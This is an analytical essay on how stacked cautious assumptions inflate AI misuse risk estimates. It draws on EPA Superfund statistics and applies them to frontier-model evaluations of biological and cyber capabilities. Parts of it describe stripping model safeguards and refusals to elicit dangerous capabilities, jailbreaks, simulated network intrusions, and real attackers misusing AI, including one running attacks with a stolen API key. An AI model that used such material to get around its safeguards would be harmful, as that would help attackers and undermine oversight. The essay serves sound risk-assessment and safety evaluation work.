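An assumption about elicitation combines how much effort attackers will make, which varies between attackers, with what the model can do given that effort, which is uncertain until somebody tries. If an assessor writes only "maximum elicitation", the reviewer should split it into these two parts, because testing can reduce uncertainty about the model but not about how hard attackers will work.

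The gpt-oss study shows that assuming a very skilled and well-funded attacker can matter a lot in one field and hardly at all in another. In biology, scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the modified version beat the expert baseline of roughly 20 percent. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused during the tests, so removing refusals could not help. Extra training raised its scores on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, possibly by chance. Wallace and colleagues tried several further techniques, and none added more than four percentage points. The assumption therefore added little conservatism to the cybersecurity result, which the reviewer could know only because OpenAI published scores with and without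 the extra effort.

Anthropic says that, in its experience, getting a model's best scientific work takes scientific expertise, skill with language models and often repeated attempts, and that performance drops rapidly when users guide the model badly. It is therefore cautious to assume that the CB-1 attacker can use the model as well as a specialist working with a language-model expert. The assumption is more realistic for CB-2, since a well-resourced team could hire such people.

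Even a test with a large computing budget may not show the most a model can do. AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving if it had more than 100 million tokens. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven earlier models, AISI found that each tenfold increase in the computing budget improved performance by about the same amount, with no sign of the gains levelling off. Under these conditions "the strongest possible elicitation" has no definite value, so the reviewer should write down the actual budget and ask what share of attackers could afford it.

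Evaluators sometimes deliberately choose elicitation methods that lower the result, so not every published figure is a worst case. To compare models over time, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget for the simulated networks, and used simple supporting software. AISI says this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate how long a task they could manage.

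### The pathway to harm

Attackers choose their own pathways and have every reason to pick an easy one, so assuming they take the easiest pathway is conservative only because they may not know which one it is. An assessor might test ten pathways with expert help and report the one that worked best, but a real attacker could settle early on a worse one. Testing more pathways also tends to raise the best result, as testing more kinds of animal did in EPA's cancer estimates.

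AISI's simulation starts with the intruder already inside the network. AISI includes this condition in its conclusion that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable business networks once somebody has given it access. The conclusion contains little compounded conservatism because it states its conditions. But a reader who remembers only the 3 successes in 10 might use 30 percent as the chance that an attack on a real company would succeed, which assumes that the intruder always gets in. If the real chance of getting in were 20 percent (an invented figure), this assumption alone would make the estimate five times too high.

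The 30 percent completion rate is uncertain. With three successes in 10 attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and more attempts would narrow it. Mythos Preview also completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent, which sounds much more alarming than finishing all of them 30 percent of the time. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether an intruder could do serious damage before reaching the last step.

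A model may score low at the end of a pathway because of an obstacle near the beginning. In April, the same model failed to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in a section of ordinary office computing, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts the following month. To assess a rule-out argument, a reviewer needs to know where the model stopped and whether an attacker could get past that point by other means.

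The list should also include the number of attempts as a separate assumption. If each attempt has an independent 30 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try 10 times will succeed at least once about 97 percent of the time. A single-attempt success rate therefore understates the chance of success for an attacker who can retry freely, and may overstate it for one who loses access after setting off the first alarm. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. They thought a well-resourced attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

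### Assumptions that often go unstated

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards, which is right for measuring what the model can do. Switching them off becomes a conservative assumption when someone uses the result to estimate risk. In a later post about an incident during its testing, AISI explained that it had turned off the developers' filters and given the models access to the open internet, and that the public does not get models under those conditions.

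How cautious it is to assume that safeguards are off depends on the model. Any determined attacker can probably remove the safeguards from gpt-oss, so for that model the assumption is close to a best estimate. Fable 5 has automated filters that block requests on dangerous topics or pass them to a weaker model, and an attacker would have to defeat the filters or steal the underlying model from Anthropic. Anthropic believes that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected biological capabilities if it made a determined attempt, but does not think that such states are currently making this a priority.

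A second common omission is the people and safeguards that might hinder the attacker. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. This was still true when AISI published results for open-weight models in July 2026. AISI says it is building tougher simulations with active defences. Anthropic's biological tests did include one obstacle, the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5 could produce viable designs that evaded at least one kind of check for 2 of 10 viruses. But no test of a model can measure the chance that an accomplice goes to the police. Unless the assessor adds a factor for this, the assessor is assuming that no accomplice will.

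Assessors may also treat success in a test as success in the real world. Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on a set of illustrated virology questions on which experts averaged 0.221, but this doesn't show how it would compare with a virologist in a laboratory. In Anthropic's biological trial, no team produced a plan that survived stress-testing without critical gaps, and the company could not physically test whether the model's designs would work.

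Anthropic gave less weight to impressive test scores because, in its experience, AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks. The inventory should list corrections like this one alongside the cautious assumptions, or the assessment will look more conservative than it is. Anthropic doesn't quantify the discount, so a reviewer can record its direction but not its size.

Finally, a threshold can contain its own margin. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss scored below o3 on average, and o3 was below the High threshold. The gap between o3 and High is therefore an extra margin, and readers don't learn how large it is.

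Developers can also make a threshold less cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic system card, that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help threat actors", but that the revised one covers only models that can substitute for scarce expertise. He calls the revised threshold strictly harder to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to its safety policy.

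The wording probably mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that, without safeguards, this model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still places it below CB-2. Under the old wording, as Mowshowitz describes it, the same evidence might well have put the model over the threshold. Anthropic reached a similar verdict on the later Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR reviewed that decision and urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with outside groups and to conduct independent risk assessments. Better tests would reduce uncertainty about what the model can do, but would not determine how much help to an attacker is too much.

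The card for Opus 5.5 describes a different kind of margin, a temporarily wider one against jailbreaks, which Anthropic chose while it worked on reducing false alarms. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The wider margin makes the safeguards stricter without changing the capability estimate or the threshold, so it belongs on a separate line. A reviewer who counted it as part of the capability estimate would think that estimate more conservative than it is.

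### Which way each assumption pushes

Uplift is a difference between two chances of success:

uplift = chance with the model − chance without it

An assumption that raises the first chance increases uplift, and one that raises the second decreases it. Assuming a more capable attacker raises both, so it isn't obvious whether uplift rises or falls.

Suppose the model's help raises an expert's chance of carrying out an attack from 60 to 66 percent, and a less able attacker's from 10 to 30 percent. The expert gains 6 percentage points and the less able attacker gains 20. An assessor who considers only the strongest attacker may therefore understate uplift, in this invented example by a factor of more than three.

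An attack can be split into two stages, making a sound plan and carrying it out. The expert has a 75 percent chance of making a sound plan and then an 80 percent chance of carrying it out, or 60 percent overall. The expert could already plan well, so the model raises the planning figure only to 82.5 percent and the total to 66 percent. The less able attacker starts with 25 percent for planning and 40 percent for execution, or 10 percent overall. If the model raises planning to 75 percent, the total becomes 30 percent.

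The weakest attacker isn't the worst case either. If a beginner has a 10 percent chance of making a sound plan and a 2 percent chance of carrying it out, a perfect plan from the model would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.2 to 2 percent. With these numbers, uplift is greatest for an attacker of middling skill, who has enough practical ability to use a good plan but could not have produced one alone.

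The answer can change if the assessment measures something other than uplift. If the expert's attack would kill ten times as many people, a 6-point gain for the expert adds three times as many expected deaths as a 20-point gain for the less able attacker. But if there are a hundred less able attackers for every expert, the less able group adds more expected deaths in total. The reviewer therefore has to check whether the result is a success rate, an uplift or an expected number of deaths before filling in the direction. Leaving out the police raises all three. If the police would stop half of all attempts, the less able attacker's chances of success with and without AI are both halved, and the uplift falls from 20 points to 10.

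Stronger elicitation can also raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on which model it is applied to. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the danger from existing open-weight models. They modified gpt-oss to bring out its dangerous abilities but lacked the capacity to do the same with the other models. As they acknowledge, this underestimates what the other models could do at worst, and so it overstates the danger gpt-oss adds. Eliciting the other models just as strongly would have lowered the estimate of added risk.

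The evidence on which attackers gain most from AI is mixed. Anthropic ran an exercise with six two-person teams, each pairing a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the three teams without a specialist outperformed all three teams with one, on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which would mean that the less specialised biologists had gained more from it.

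However, six teams is a very small sample. If all six had been equally good, there would still have been a one-in-five chance that the top two both came from the non-specialist group. Anthropic also doesn't describe any comparison teams working without the model, so it is unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. In Anthropic's chemical tests, by contrast, the model provided more capability to users with more expertise.

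A better test would have people at several skill levels attempt the same task with and without the model, and compare how much each group gains. Until somebody has done this for the relevant kind of attack, the list should give the direction of the attacker-skill assumption as "unknown". An assessor who wants an upper bound on uplift should estimate uplift for more than one type of attacker and report the largest estimate.

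## Calculating how far a stack of upper bounds overshoots

A reviewer who has listed the assumptions and noted roughly where each falls in its range can work out where the combined estimate falls. If an assessor multiplies three inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, the result will usually lie above the 95th percentile of the risk. The size of the overshoot depends on the number of inputs, how widely each varies and how high the assessor set them.

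### The percentile of a product

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, thought a formula might explain the effect better than the often-cited numerical examples. He applied his approach to independent lognormal inputs, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Many quantities in risk assessment, such as radon readings in Pennsylvania homes, look roughly lognormal. They can't fall below zero, and most values are modest but a few are very large.

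The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The logarithm of a lognormal input follows a bell curve, and adding independent quantities that follow bell curves gives another bell curve, so the product of independent lognormal inputs is also lognormal. As QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties* explains, the variances of the logarithms add. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, σ, which measures how spread out a bell curve is. If the logarithms of the inputs have standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the logarithm of the product has standard deviation √Σσ², the square root of the sum of their squares.

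On any bell curve, a given percentile lies a fixed number of standard deviations from the middle. This number, z, is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 1.28 for the 90th. An assessor who sets every input at the same percentile moves each logarithm up by zσ, and so moves the logarithm of the product up by z × Σσ. Dividing by the product's own spread gives the number of standard deviations between the stack and the median. The function Φ, which statistical tables and spreadsheets provide, converts that number into a percentile:

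percentile of the stack = Φ(z × Σσ / √Σσ²)

If all n inputs have the same spread, the formula simplifies to Φ(z√n). For three inputs at their 95th percentiles, z√n is 1.645 × 1.732, or about 2.85, so the product lies at the 99.8th percentile. The table gives the results for up to five such inputs, and its last column shows a common miscalculation.

| Inputs set at their 95th percentile | Percentile of the product | Chance that the estimate is too low | Chance from multiplying the 5 percents |
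|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 99.95th | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

As Bogen noted, the starting percentile also matters. Three inputs at their 75th percentiles put the product at only its 88th percentile, while three at their 99th leave a chance of about 1 in 36,000 that the estimate is too low. Inputs at their medians put the product at its median, so there is no compounding. Lenient inputs compound in the other direction, and three at their 5th percentiles put the product at about its 0.2nd percentile.

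All of this assumes that the inputs are independent. If they tend to be high together, the stack is less extreme than the formula implies.

### Why multiplying the chances of error is wrong

The miscalculation in the last column starts from the correct premise that each input has a 5 percent chance of exceeding its bound. Multiplying five of these chances gives about 1 in 3 million, which some critics of EPA took to be the chance that the final estimate was too low. Finkel says this argument "borders on an exercise in sleight-of-hand" and cites a 1987 draft by the consulting firm Environ.

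The chance that all five inputs exceed their bounds is 1 in 3 million, but the estimate can also be too low because one input far exceeds its bound while the others stay below theirs. Suppose an assessor sets an upper bound of 10 on each of two inputs, for a product of 100. If the true values are 40 and 3, the true product is 120, which is higher than the estimate. For two equally uncertain lognormal inputs, three quarters of all underestimates have only one input above its bound.

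Finkel's correction is right, but his comparison exaggerates the size of the error. He contrasts the false 1 in 3 million, which is for five inputs, with a true figure of 1 in 500, which is for three, so a reader could easily conclude that the critics were wrong by a factor of about 6,000. With three inputs, the shortcut gives 1 in 8,000 when the answer is about 1 in 460, a 17-fold error. With five, it gives 1 in 3 million when the answer is about 1 in 8,500, a nearly 400-fold error. The critics were still right that five stacked upper bounds are very unlikely to produce an underestimate.

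The mistake is most dangerous in a rule-out argument. A developer that stacked five such assumptions and then used the shortcut would underestimate its chance of wrongly clearing a model by a factor of nearly 400.

### When one input varies much more than the others

The number of inputs can be a poor guide to the amount of compounding, because Σσ / √Σσ² equals √n only when the spreads are equal. If one spread is much larger than the rest, the ratio is close to 1, and the product lies only slightly above the percentile the assessor chose for that input.

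In Evans and Walker's three-factor example from the first section, the assessor knows the inputs to within factors of 1.2, 2 and 5. If those limits are 95th percentiles, the stack lies at about the 99th percentile, rather than the 99.8th it would reach if the three spreads were equal. Two inputs with equal spreads would compound about as much. A fourth input known to within a factor of 1.1 would make almost no difference.

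EPA staff made this their main argument in 2004 when they defended the agency's practice of combining cautious values. They were answering a claim that combining two 95th percentiles gives a result above the 99th percentile and that combining three gives one above the 99.9th. The staff accepted the claim for inputs with the same variability and distribution shape, but said such cases were rare. They conceded slightly too much, since three equally spread lognormal inputs only reach the 99.8th percentile.

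In their own example, a chemical's concentration varies by three orders of magnitude, while the other inputs vary by about 25 percent in either direction. Suppose there are two other inputs, all three are lognormal, and each range covers 95 percent of cases. If the assessor uses the mean concentration and the 95th percentiles of the other two, the result is at about the 86th percentile of exposure. With the 95th percentile for concentration and the medians of the others, the result is almost exactly at the 95th. Using the 95th percentile for all three raises it only to the 97th.

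A reviewer of an AI misuse assessment should therefore look for the most variable input first. For instance, extra elicitation barely raised gpt-oss's hacking scores, so the assumption that attackers would use it can't have changed the cyber estimate much. An assumption about whether the attacker can get into the network could change it much more.

The reviewer must also check what a label such as "95 percent" refers to. For contaminated soil, EPA often used the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the average concentration. This limit allows for uncertainty about the average, so it moves closer to the average as samples accumulate. On a one-acre site, it is close to the average with 300 samples but may be much higher with three. The 95th percentile of the samples is the concentration that only the dirtiest 5 percent exceed, and it stays high however many samples are taken. Treating the confidence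 limit as a 95th percentile in the formula would greatly overstate the conservatism.

### Measuring the overshoot as a ratio

A percentile shows how unlikely the estimate is to be too low, but not by how much it is too high. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared the percentile with a second measure, the ratio

F = stacked estimate / risk at the percentile chosen for the inputs

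If an assessor sets every input at its 95th percentile, F is the resulting estimate divided by the 95th percentile of the risk distribution, so F is 1 when the conservatism has not compounded.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same stack. Take three inputs with equal spreads, each set at its 95th percentile. Their product is at the 99.8th percentile whether the spreads are wide or narrow. But if each 95th percentile is only 10 percent above the median, F is about 1.13, a small overshoot of 13 percent. If each is twice the median, F is about 2.4, and if each is ten times the median, F is about 18. With five inputs, the last two figures rise to about 7 and 580.

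A reviewer deciding whether a stack is worth correcting should usually look at F before the percentile. Even an estimate at the 99.8th percentile isn't worth refining if it is only 13 percent too high.

Cullen calculated both measures for simple products of lognormal inputs, then applied them to five published simulations of more complicated cases. Compounding was dramatic in some and less notable in others. Two likely reasons for the difference are unequal spreads among the inputs and the use of operations other than multiplication in real assessments.

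Adding upper bounds has a milder effect than multiplying them. Suppose a site contains ten carcinogens and the assessor overstates the risk of each one threefold. The total is also three times too high, because a sum can't be overstated by a larger factor than its most overstated term. Multiplying ten factors that are each three times too high would make the result about 59,000 times too high. The EPA staff paper cites a 1997 analysis by Cogliano, who found that the sum of upper bounds for several carcinogens became increasingly improbable as the number of carcinogens grew, but was only two to five times higher than central estimates of the overall risk. Similarly, adding up the risks from several kinds of attacker compounds conservatism much less than multiplying several cautious assumptions about a single attacker.

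### The evidence from Superfund

Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up toxic sites, is a good test of the theory because EPA stated how cautious it wanted to be. Burmaster and Harris (1993) wrote in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* that EPA had decided no more than 5 to 10 percent of the people who might be exposed should face a cancer risk above its goal, which amounts to aiming for the 90th to 95th percentile. They argued that the methods and inputs EPA then prescribed in its guidance compounded conservative assumptions, so that clean-ups would protect people far more than the agency had intended.

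Poulter (1998), in *Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment*, reports one of Burmaster and Harris's examples, a risk assessment for people swallowing soil contaminated with chloroform. New Jersey's environmental agency had chosen upper bounds for three exposure factors and obtained a risk of 8.3 in 1,000,000. Burmaster and Harris compared this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws every input from its distribution to produce a distribution of the result. The simulation's 95th percentile was 0.95 in 1,000,000, so F was nearly 9. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 would order a clean-up based on the first figure but not the second. But a state agency chose the inputs, so the example is weaker evidence about EPA's own guidance.

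Hembra (1993) gave a milder description of that guidance in *Risk Assessment Process and Issues*, congressional testimony from the same year on behalf of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies. He said the guidance called for average values for many factors, such as body weight and the concentration of the contaminant, and high values only for the most variable ones, such as how long people live at a site and how much water they drink. Hembra expected this to produce a "conservative, but not extreme" description of exposure, although his office had not checked how closely EPA followed its guidance.

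Dawoud and Purucker, who worked for a contractor that managed nuclear sites for the US Department of Energy, tested EPA's default inputs in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (1996). For each way a resident might be exposed, they compared EPA's default estimate with a simulation. The default estimates were 0.9 to 1.8 times the simulated 95th percentile for groundwater and 0.7 to 7.2 times for soil.

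The case of a carcinogen in drinking water shows why the groundwater ratios were so low. EPA assumed that a resident drinks 2 litres a day for 30 years. In the distributions that Dawoud and Purucker used, 2 litres is at about the 88th percentile (z = 1.18, with a spread of 0.49), and 30 years in one home is at about the 93rd (z = 1.50, with a spread of 0.95). When inputs are at different percentiles, each needs its own z:

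(1.18 × 0.49 + 1.50 × 0.95) / √(0.49² + 0.95²) ≈ 1.87

This corresponds to the 97th percentile. EPA's values for body weight and days at home each year were also slightly cautious, and they raise it to about the 98th. In the simulation, the default estimate was just above the 97.5th percentile and 1.6 times the 95th. The overshoot was modest because the length of residence accounted for 77 percent of the variation in the result, so compounding across the other inputs added little.

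The largest overshoot was for adults swallowing soil that contained a chemical with toxic effects other than cancer. EPA's default estimate was 7.2 times the simulated 95th percentile and about four times the highest value in the simulation. EPA assumed that adults swallow 100 milligrams of soil a day, all of it from the contaminated site, while Dawoud and Purucker allowed at most 50 milligrams, and at most half of it from the site. Together, these two doublings account for the whole fourfold excess. Stacking high percentiles can't explain it, because no combination of values within the simulated ranges can exceed their joint maximum.

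If 50 milligrams really is the maximum, EPA should have removed this kind of excess by replacing a wrong number, which requires no theory of compounding. If some adults swallow more, the simulation's range was too narrow, and that accounts for part of the apparent overshoot. Dawoud and Purucker chose the limit partly because other studies suggested that 50 milligrams was probably an overestimate.

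Burmaster and Harris were therefore right about some exposures, but their complaint doesn't hold for Superfund assessments in general. Poulter says that stacked estimates often exceed the 95th percentile, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. She also cites Roy Smith's 1994 study of one Superfund site, where estimates that followed EPA's guidance were close to the simulated 95th percentile. A reviewer can't tell from the guidance alone whether an assessment's estimates are close to the 95th percentile or far above it, and has to do the calculation for that assessment.

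### Comparing the stack with the mean

For decisions about whether a safeguard is worth its cost, the relevant comparison is with the mean. Finkel points out that the mean can be far above the median when uncertainty is large. In one of his examples, the best estimate is one death a year, but there is a 20 percent chance the true figure is 0.1 and a 20 percent chance it is 10. The true figure is as likely to be ten times lower as ten times higher, but the mean is 2.62, because the high figure is nine deaths above the best estimate and the low figure is only 0.9 below it.

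For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), so it grows very quickly as the spread increases. Finkel uses the case of three factors, each uncertain by "a factor of 100", meaning that a range from a hundredth of the best estimate to a hundred times it extends about two standard deviations in each direction on the logarithmic scale. Each factor then has a σ of about 2.3, and their product has a σ of about 4. The table gives the results for this case and for smaller and larger uncertainties, all as multiples of the median risk.

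| Uncertainty in each of three factors | 95th percentile of the product | Mean | Three stacked 90th percentiles | Three stacked 95th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 27 | 7 | 84 | 290 |
| Factor of 100 | 700 | 2,800 | 7,000 | 86,000 |
| Factor of 1,000 | 19,000 | 59 million | 580,000 | 25 million |

In Finkel's case, the middle row, the mean is four times the 95th percentile. An official who used the true 95th percentile would have only a 5 percent chance of underestimating the risk, but the figure would be far too low for weighing costs and benefits. Stacking three 90th percentiles gives an estimate at the 98.7th percentile, yet it is only 2.5 times the mean. An estimate can therefore be very unlikely to be too low without being far above the mean. Stacking three 95th percentiles gives an estimate 30 times the mean, which Finkel agrees is much too high when judged against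 the mean.

The overshoot is largest at intermediate levels of uncertainty. Three stacked 95th percentiles are about 40 times the mean when each input is uncertain by a factor of 10, but less than half the mean when each is uncertain by a factor of 1,000. For independent inputs, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, so the overall overshoot is the product of the individual overshoots. The 95th percentile of a lognormal input is never more than about 3.9 times its mean, however uncertain the input is. A stack of three is therefore at most about 58 times the mean, and a stack of five at most about 870 times.

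A set of measurements can also have a mean above its 95th percentile. EPA staff give the hypothetical example of 100 soil samples, of which 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million and the mean is about 19.5. (Their paper prints 1.947, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) An assessor who replaced the 95th percentile with the mean to make the estimate less conservative would raise it almost 20-fold. However, the staff say the mean is below the 95th percentile in the vast majority of cases that EPA sees.

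Finkel's argument is weaker when the quantity is a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1 and a lognormal distribution has no upper limit. In his case, half of the mean comes from risks more than 8 million times the median, which have a combined chance of about 1 in 30,000. If the median risk to a person is 1 in 1,000,000, those risks would exceed 1. Capping the risk at 1 cuts the mean from 2,800 to about 1,100 times the median, which is still above the 95th percentile. But if the median is 1 in 10,000, the cap cuts the mean to about 240 times the median, well below the 95th percentile. Three stacked 90th percentiles are then about 30 times the mean instead of 2.5 times.

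This matters for AI misuse, where some inputs are chances of success far above 1 in 1,000,000. AISI's test model, for example, completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With inputs like these, a reviewer should not assume that a high mean justifies stacking upper bounds.

Because a probability cannot exceed 1, there is also a limit to how far the stack can overshoot. Suppose an attack needs four steps, and the best estimate for each is a 50 percent chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. The overall chance is about 6 percent, so an assessor who treats every step as certain overshoots by a factor of 16 at most. If the best estimate for each step is 10 percent, the limit is 10,000. A reviewer can calculate this limit from a rough best estimate for each step, without knowing what share of attackers could manage it.

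## Checking whether the attacker's resources, skill and route depend on one another

The formula for a stack's percentile assumes that the inputs are independent, but in AI misuse they often aren't. An attacker with money can hire people who know how to get the best out of a model, so resources and elicitation skill tend to be high together. Attackers, unlike pollutants, also choose their route to harm. Dependence can remove much of the compounding from a stack when inputs tend to be high or low together, but it can add to the compounding when one input tends to be low while another is high.

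### How much dependence changes the result

Statisticians often measure dependence by correlation, which is 0 for independent quantities, 1 for quantities that rise and fall in lockstep, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Take three lognormal inputs with equal spreads, each set at its 95th percentile, and let ρ be the correlation between the logarithms of each pair. The variance of the product's logarithm is then 3 + 6ρ times that of a single input, and the stack lies at the percentile

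Φ(1.645 × 3 / √(3 + 6ρ))

The last two columns of the table give the overshoot ratio F from the previous section.

| Dependence between the three inputs | Percentile of the stack | Chance that the estimate is too low | F if each bound is twice the median | F if each bound is ten times the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 99.8th | 0.2 percent | 2.4 | 18.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 98th | 2.2 percent | 1.5 | 3.6 |
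| Perfect (ρ = 1) | 95th | 5 percent | 1 | 1 |

With perfect dependence, all three inputs exceed their bounds together, so the conservatism doesn't compound. When the inputs vary widely, even a correlation of 0.5 removes most of the overshoot.

Dependence can come from the assessor's ignorance as well as from differences between attackers. If an assessor relying on tests has underestimated how well a model can plan an attack, they have probably also underestimated how well it can troubleshoot one.

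Often nobody knows how the inputs depend on one another. We can then guarantee only that the true product exceeds the product of the three bounds at most 15 percent of the time. A product of positive inputs can exceed the product of their bounds only if at least one input exceeds its own bound. Each input has a 5 percent chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one does is no more than the sum of those chances, 15 percent.

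The chance would reach 15 percent only in an unusual case, where no two inputs ever exceed their bounds together and each excess is large enough to outweigh how far the other two inputs fall below their bounds. If the logarithms of the inputs jointly follow a normal distribution, the chance is never above 5 percent. But a developer who bases a rule-out argument on three 95 percent bounds, without examining the inputs' dependence or the shape of their distributions, can claim only 85 percent confidence, or 75 percent with five bounds.

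### A population of would-be attackers

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people or groups who want to misuse a model, ten are well-resourced. Six of those ten (60 percent) can elicit the model expertly, but only about 20 of the other 990 (2 percent) can. Expert elicitors therefore make up 2.58 percent of the population.

An assessor who assumed independence would multiply 1 percent by 2.58 percent and conclude that 0.026 percent of attackers have both resources and expertise. In the example, six of the 1,000 attackers have both, which is 0.6 percent, or 23 times the assessor's estimate. The size of this gap depends on the invented figures. If only 10 percent of the well-resourced attackers had the expertise, the true share would be about five times the estimate.

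The combination is therefore much more likely than it would be if the assumptions were independent, though it still describes only 6 attackers in 1,000. Once the assessor has assumed a well-resourced attacker, also assuming expert elicitation adds little conservatism, because treating a 60 percent chance as a certainty overstates it by a factor of 1.7. For one of the other 990 attackers, the same assumption would overstate the chance 50-fold.

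A reviewer can check whether any two assumptions depend on each other by asking whether learning that the first was true would change their estimate of the second. If it would, they should estimate the second assuming the first is true. If the reviewer knows only that 10 attackers have resources and about 26 have expertise, the number with both could be anything from 0 to 10, so the estimate should be a range from 0 to 1 percent.

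About 20 of the 26 expert elicitors in this population are not well-resourced, so an assessor shouldn't assume that a skilled attacker is also well-resourced.

Measurements of real attackers are scarce. The closest comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The study gave each account a risk score based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the score once skill was removed from it. If three inputs were correlated that weakly, the stack would still lie at about the 99th percentile.

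An assessor needs a slightly different correlation, between an attacker's resources and their ability to draw out a model's capabilities. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample wasn't random. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that the most dangerous users of a model are always the most skilled.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a similarly mixed picture. Groups linked to China and North Korea took sophisticated approaches to finding software flaws with AI. Yet the first attacker Google caught with a "zero-day" exploit that it believes AI helped develop was a criminal one. (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

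AI may be weakening the link. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Some didn't pay for the computing. One extortionist stole a victim's API key, a credential that lets software use a paid AI service, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks. An inventory that records only an attacker's budget would miss this stolen access. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show what lone attackers can do but not how many are doing it.

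If better tools let 20 percent of the other 990 attackers elicit a model expertly, instead of 2 percent, the number of experts without resources would rise from about 20 to 198. There would still be six well-resourced experts, but the independence calculation would now be wrong by a factor of only about three. An assessment that considered only the worst-case attacker would show no change, because that attacker would be as rare as before.

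### Cox's objection to multiplying the averages

Terrorism analysts had already argued about this problem. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence multiplies the chance that somebody attempts an attack by the chance that the attempt succeeds and the harm if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations among the three. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that such correlations can reverse the formula's ranking of risks.

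An invented example shows how. Half the people who might attempt attack A are capable, with a 40 percent chance of success, and would kill 100 people if they succeeded. The other half have a 10 percent chance and would kill 20. The average chance is 25 percent and the average toll is 60, so multiplying the averages gives 15 expected deaths per attempt. But the people most likely to succeed would also do the most harm, and the correct figure is 21:

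(0.4 × 100 + 0.1 × 20) / 2 = 21

Anyone attempting attack B has a 30 percent chance of killing 60 people, which is 18 expected deaths per attempt. If the two attacks are equally likely, the formula ranks B above A even though A is worse.

Stacking the highest values for attack A gives 40 deaths, nearly twice the correct figure. A reviewer who replaced each high value with an average would get 15, which is too low. When the factors are positively dependent, stacking upper bounds overstates the risk less than it would if they were independent, but multiplying the averages understates it. To get the correct figure, the reviewer has to work out the result for each type of attacker and then average those results.

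A committee of the US National Academies agreed with Cox on the main point. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted the three components as a way of thinking about risk, but found that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. But it judged the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, which use the same formula, to be near the state of the art. Those models drew on extensive data, and analysts had checked them against actual events.

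The committee distinguished dependence from feedback. In principle, analysts can handle dependence by estimating each component given the others and then multiplying, as in the inventory of assumptions. Feedback is harder to handle, because a choice that changes one component can change the others. Even flood risk involves some feedback, since better defences encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when the defences fail. With terrorism, the attacker may respond to the defences directly.

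Guru and colleagues added the parts of their risk score instead of multiplying them. Under multiplication, an account that had built working malware but had no known victim would score zero, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. But as they acknowledge, the total doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so a reviewer can't use it in place of a probability.

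### When the attacker chooses the route

EPA's assumption that someone spends a lifetime at the most polluted spot was cautious because people don't look for such places to live, and chemicals don't target the most vulnerable people. An attacker, however, may well look for the weakest point in a defence, so assuming they will take the easiest route may be accurate rather than cautious.

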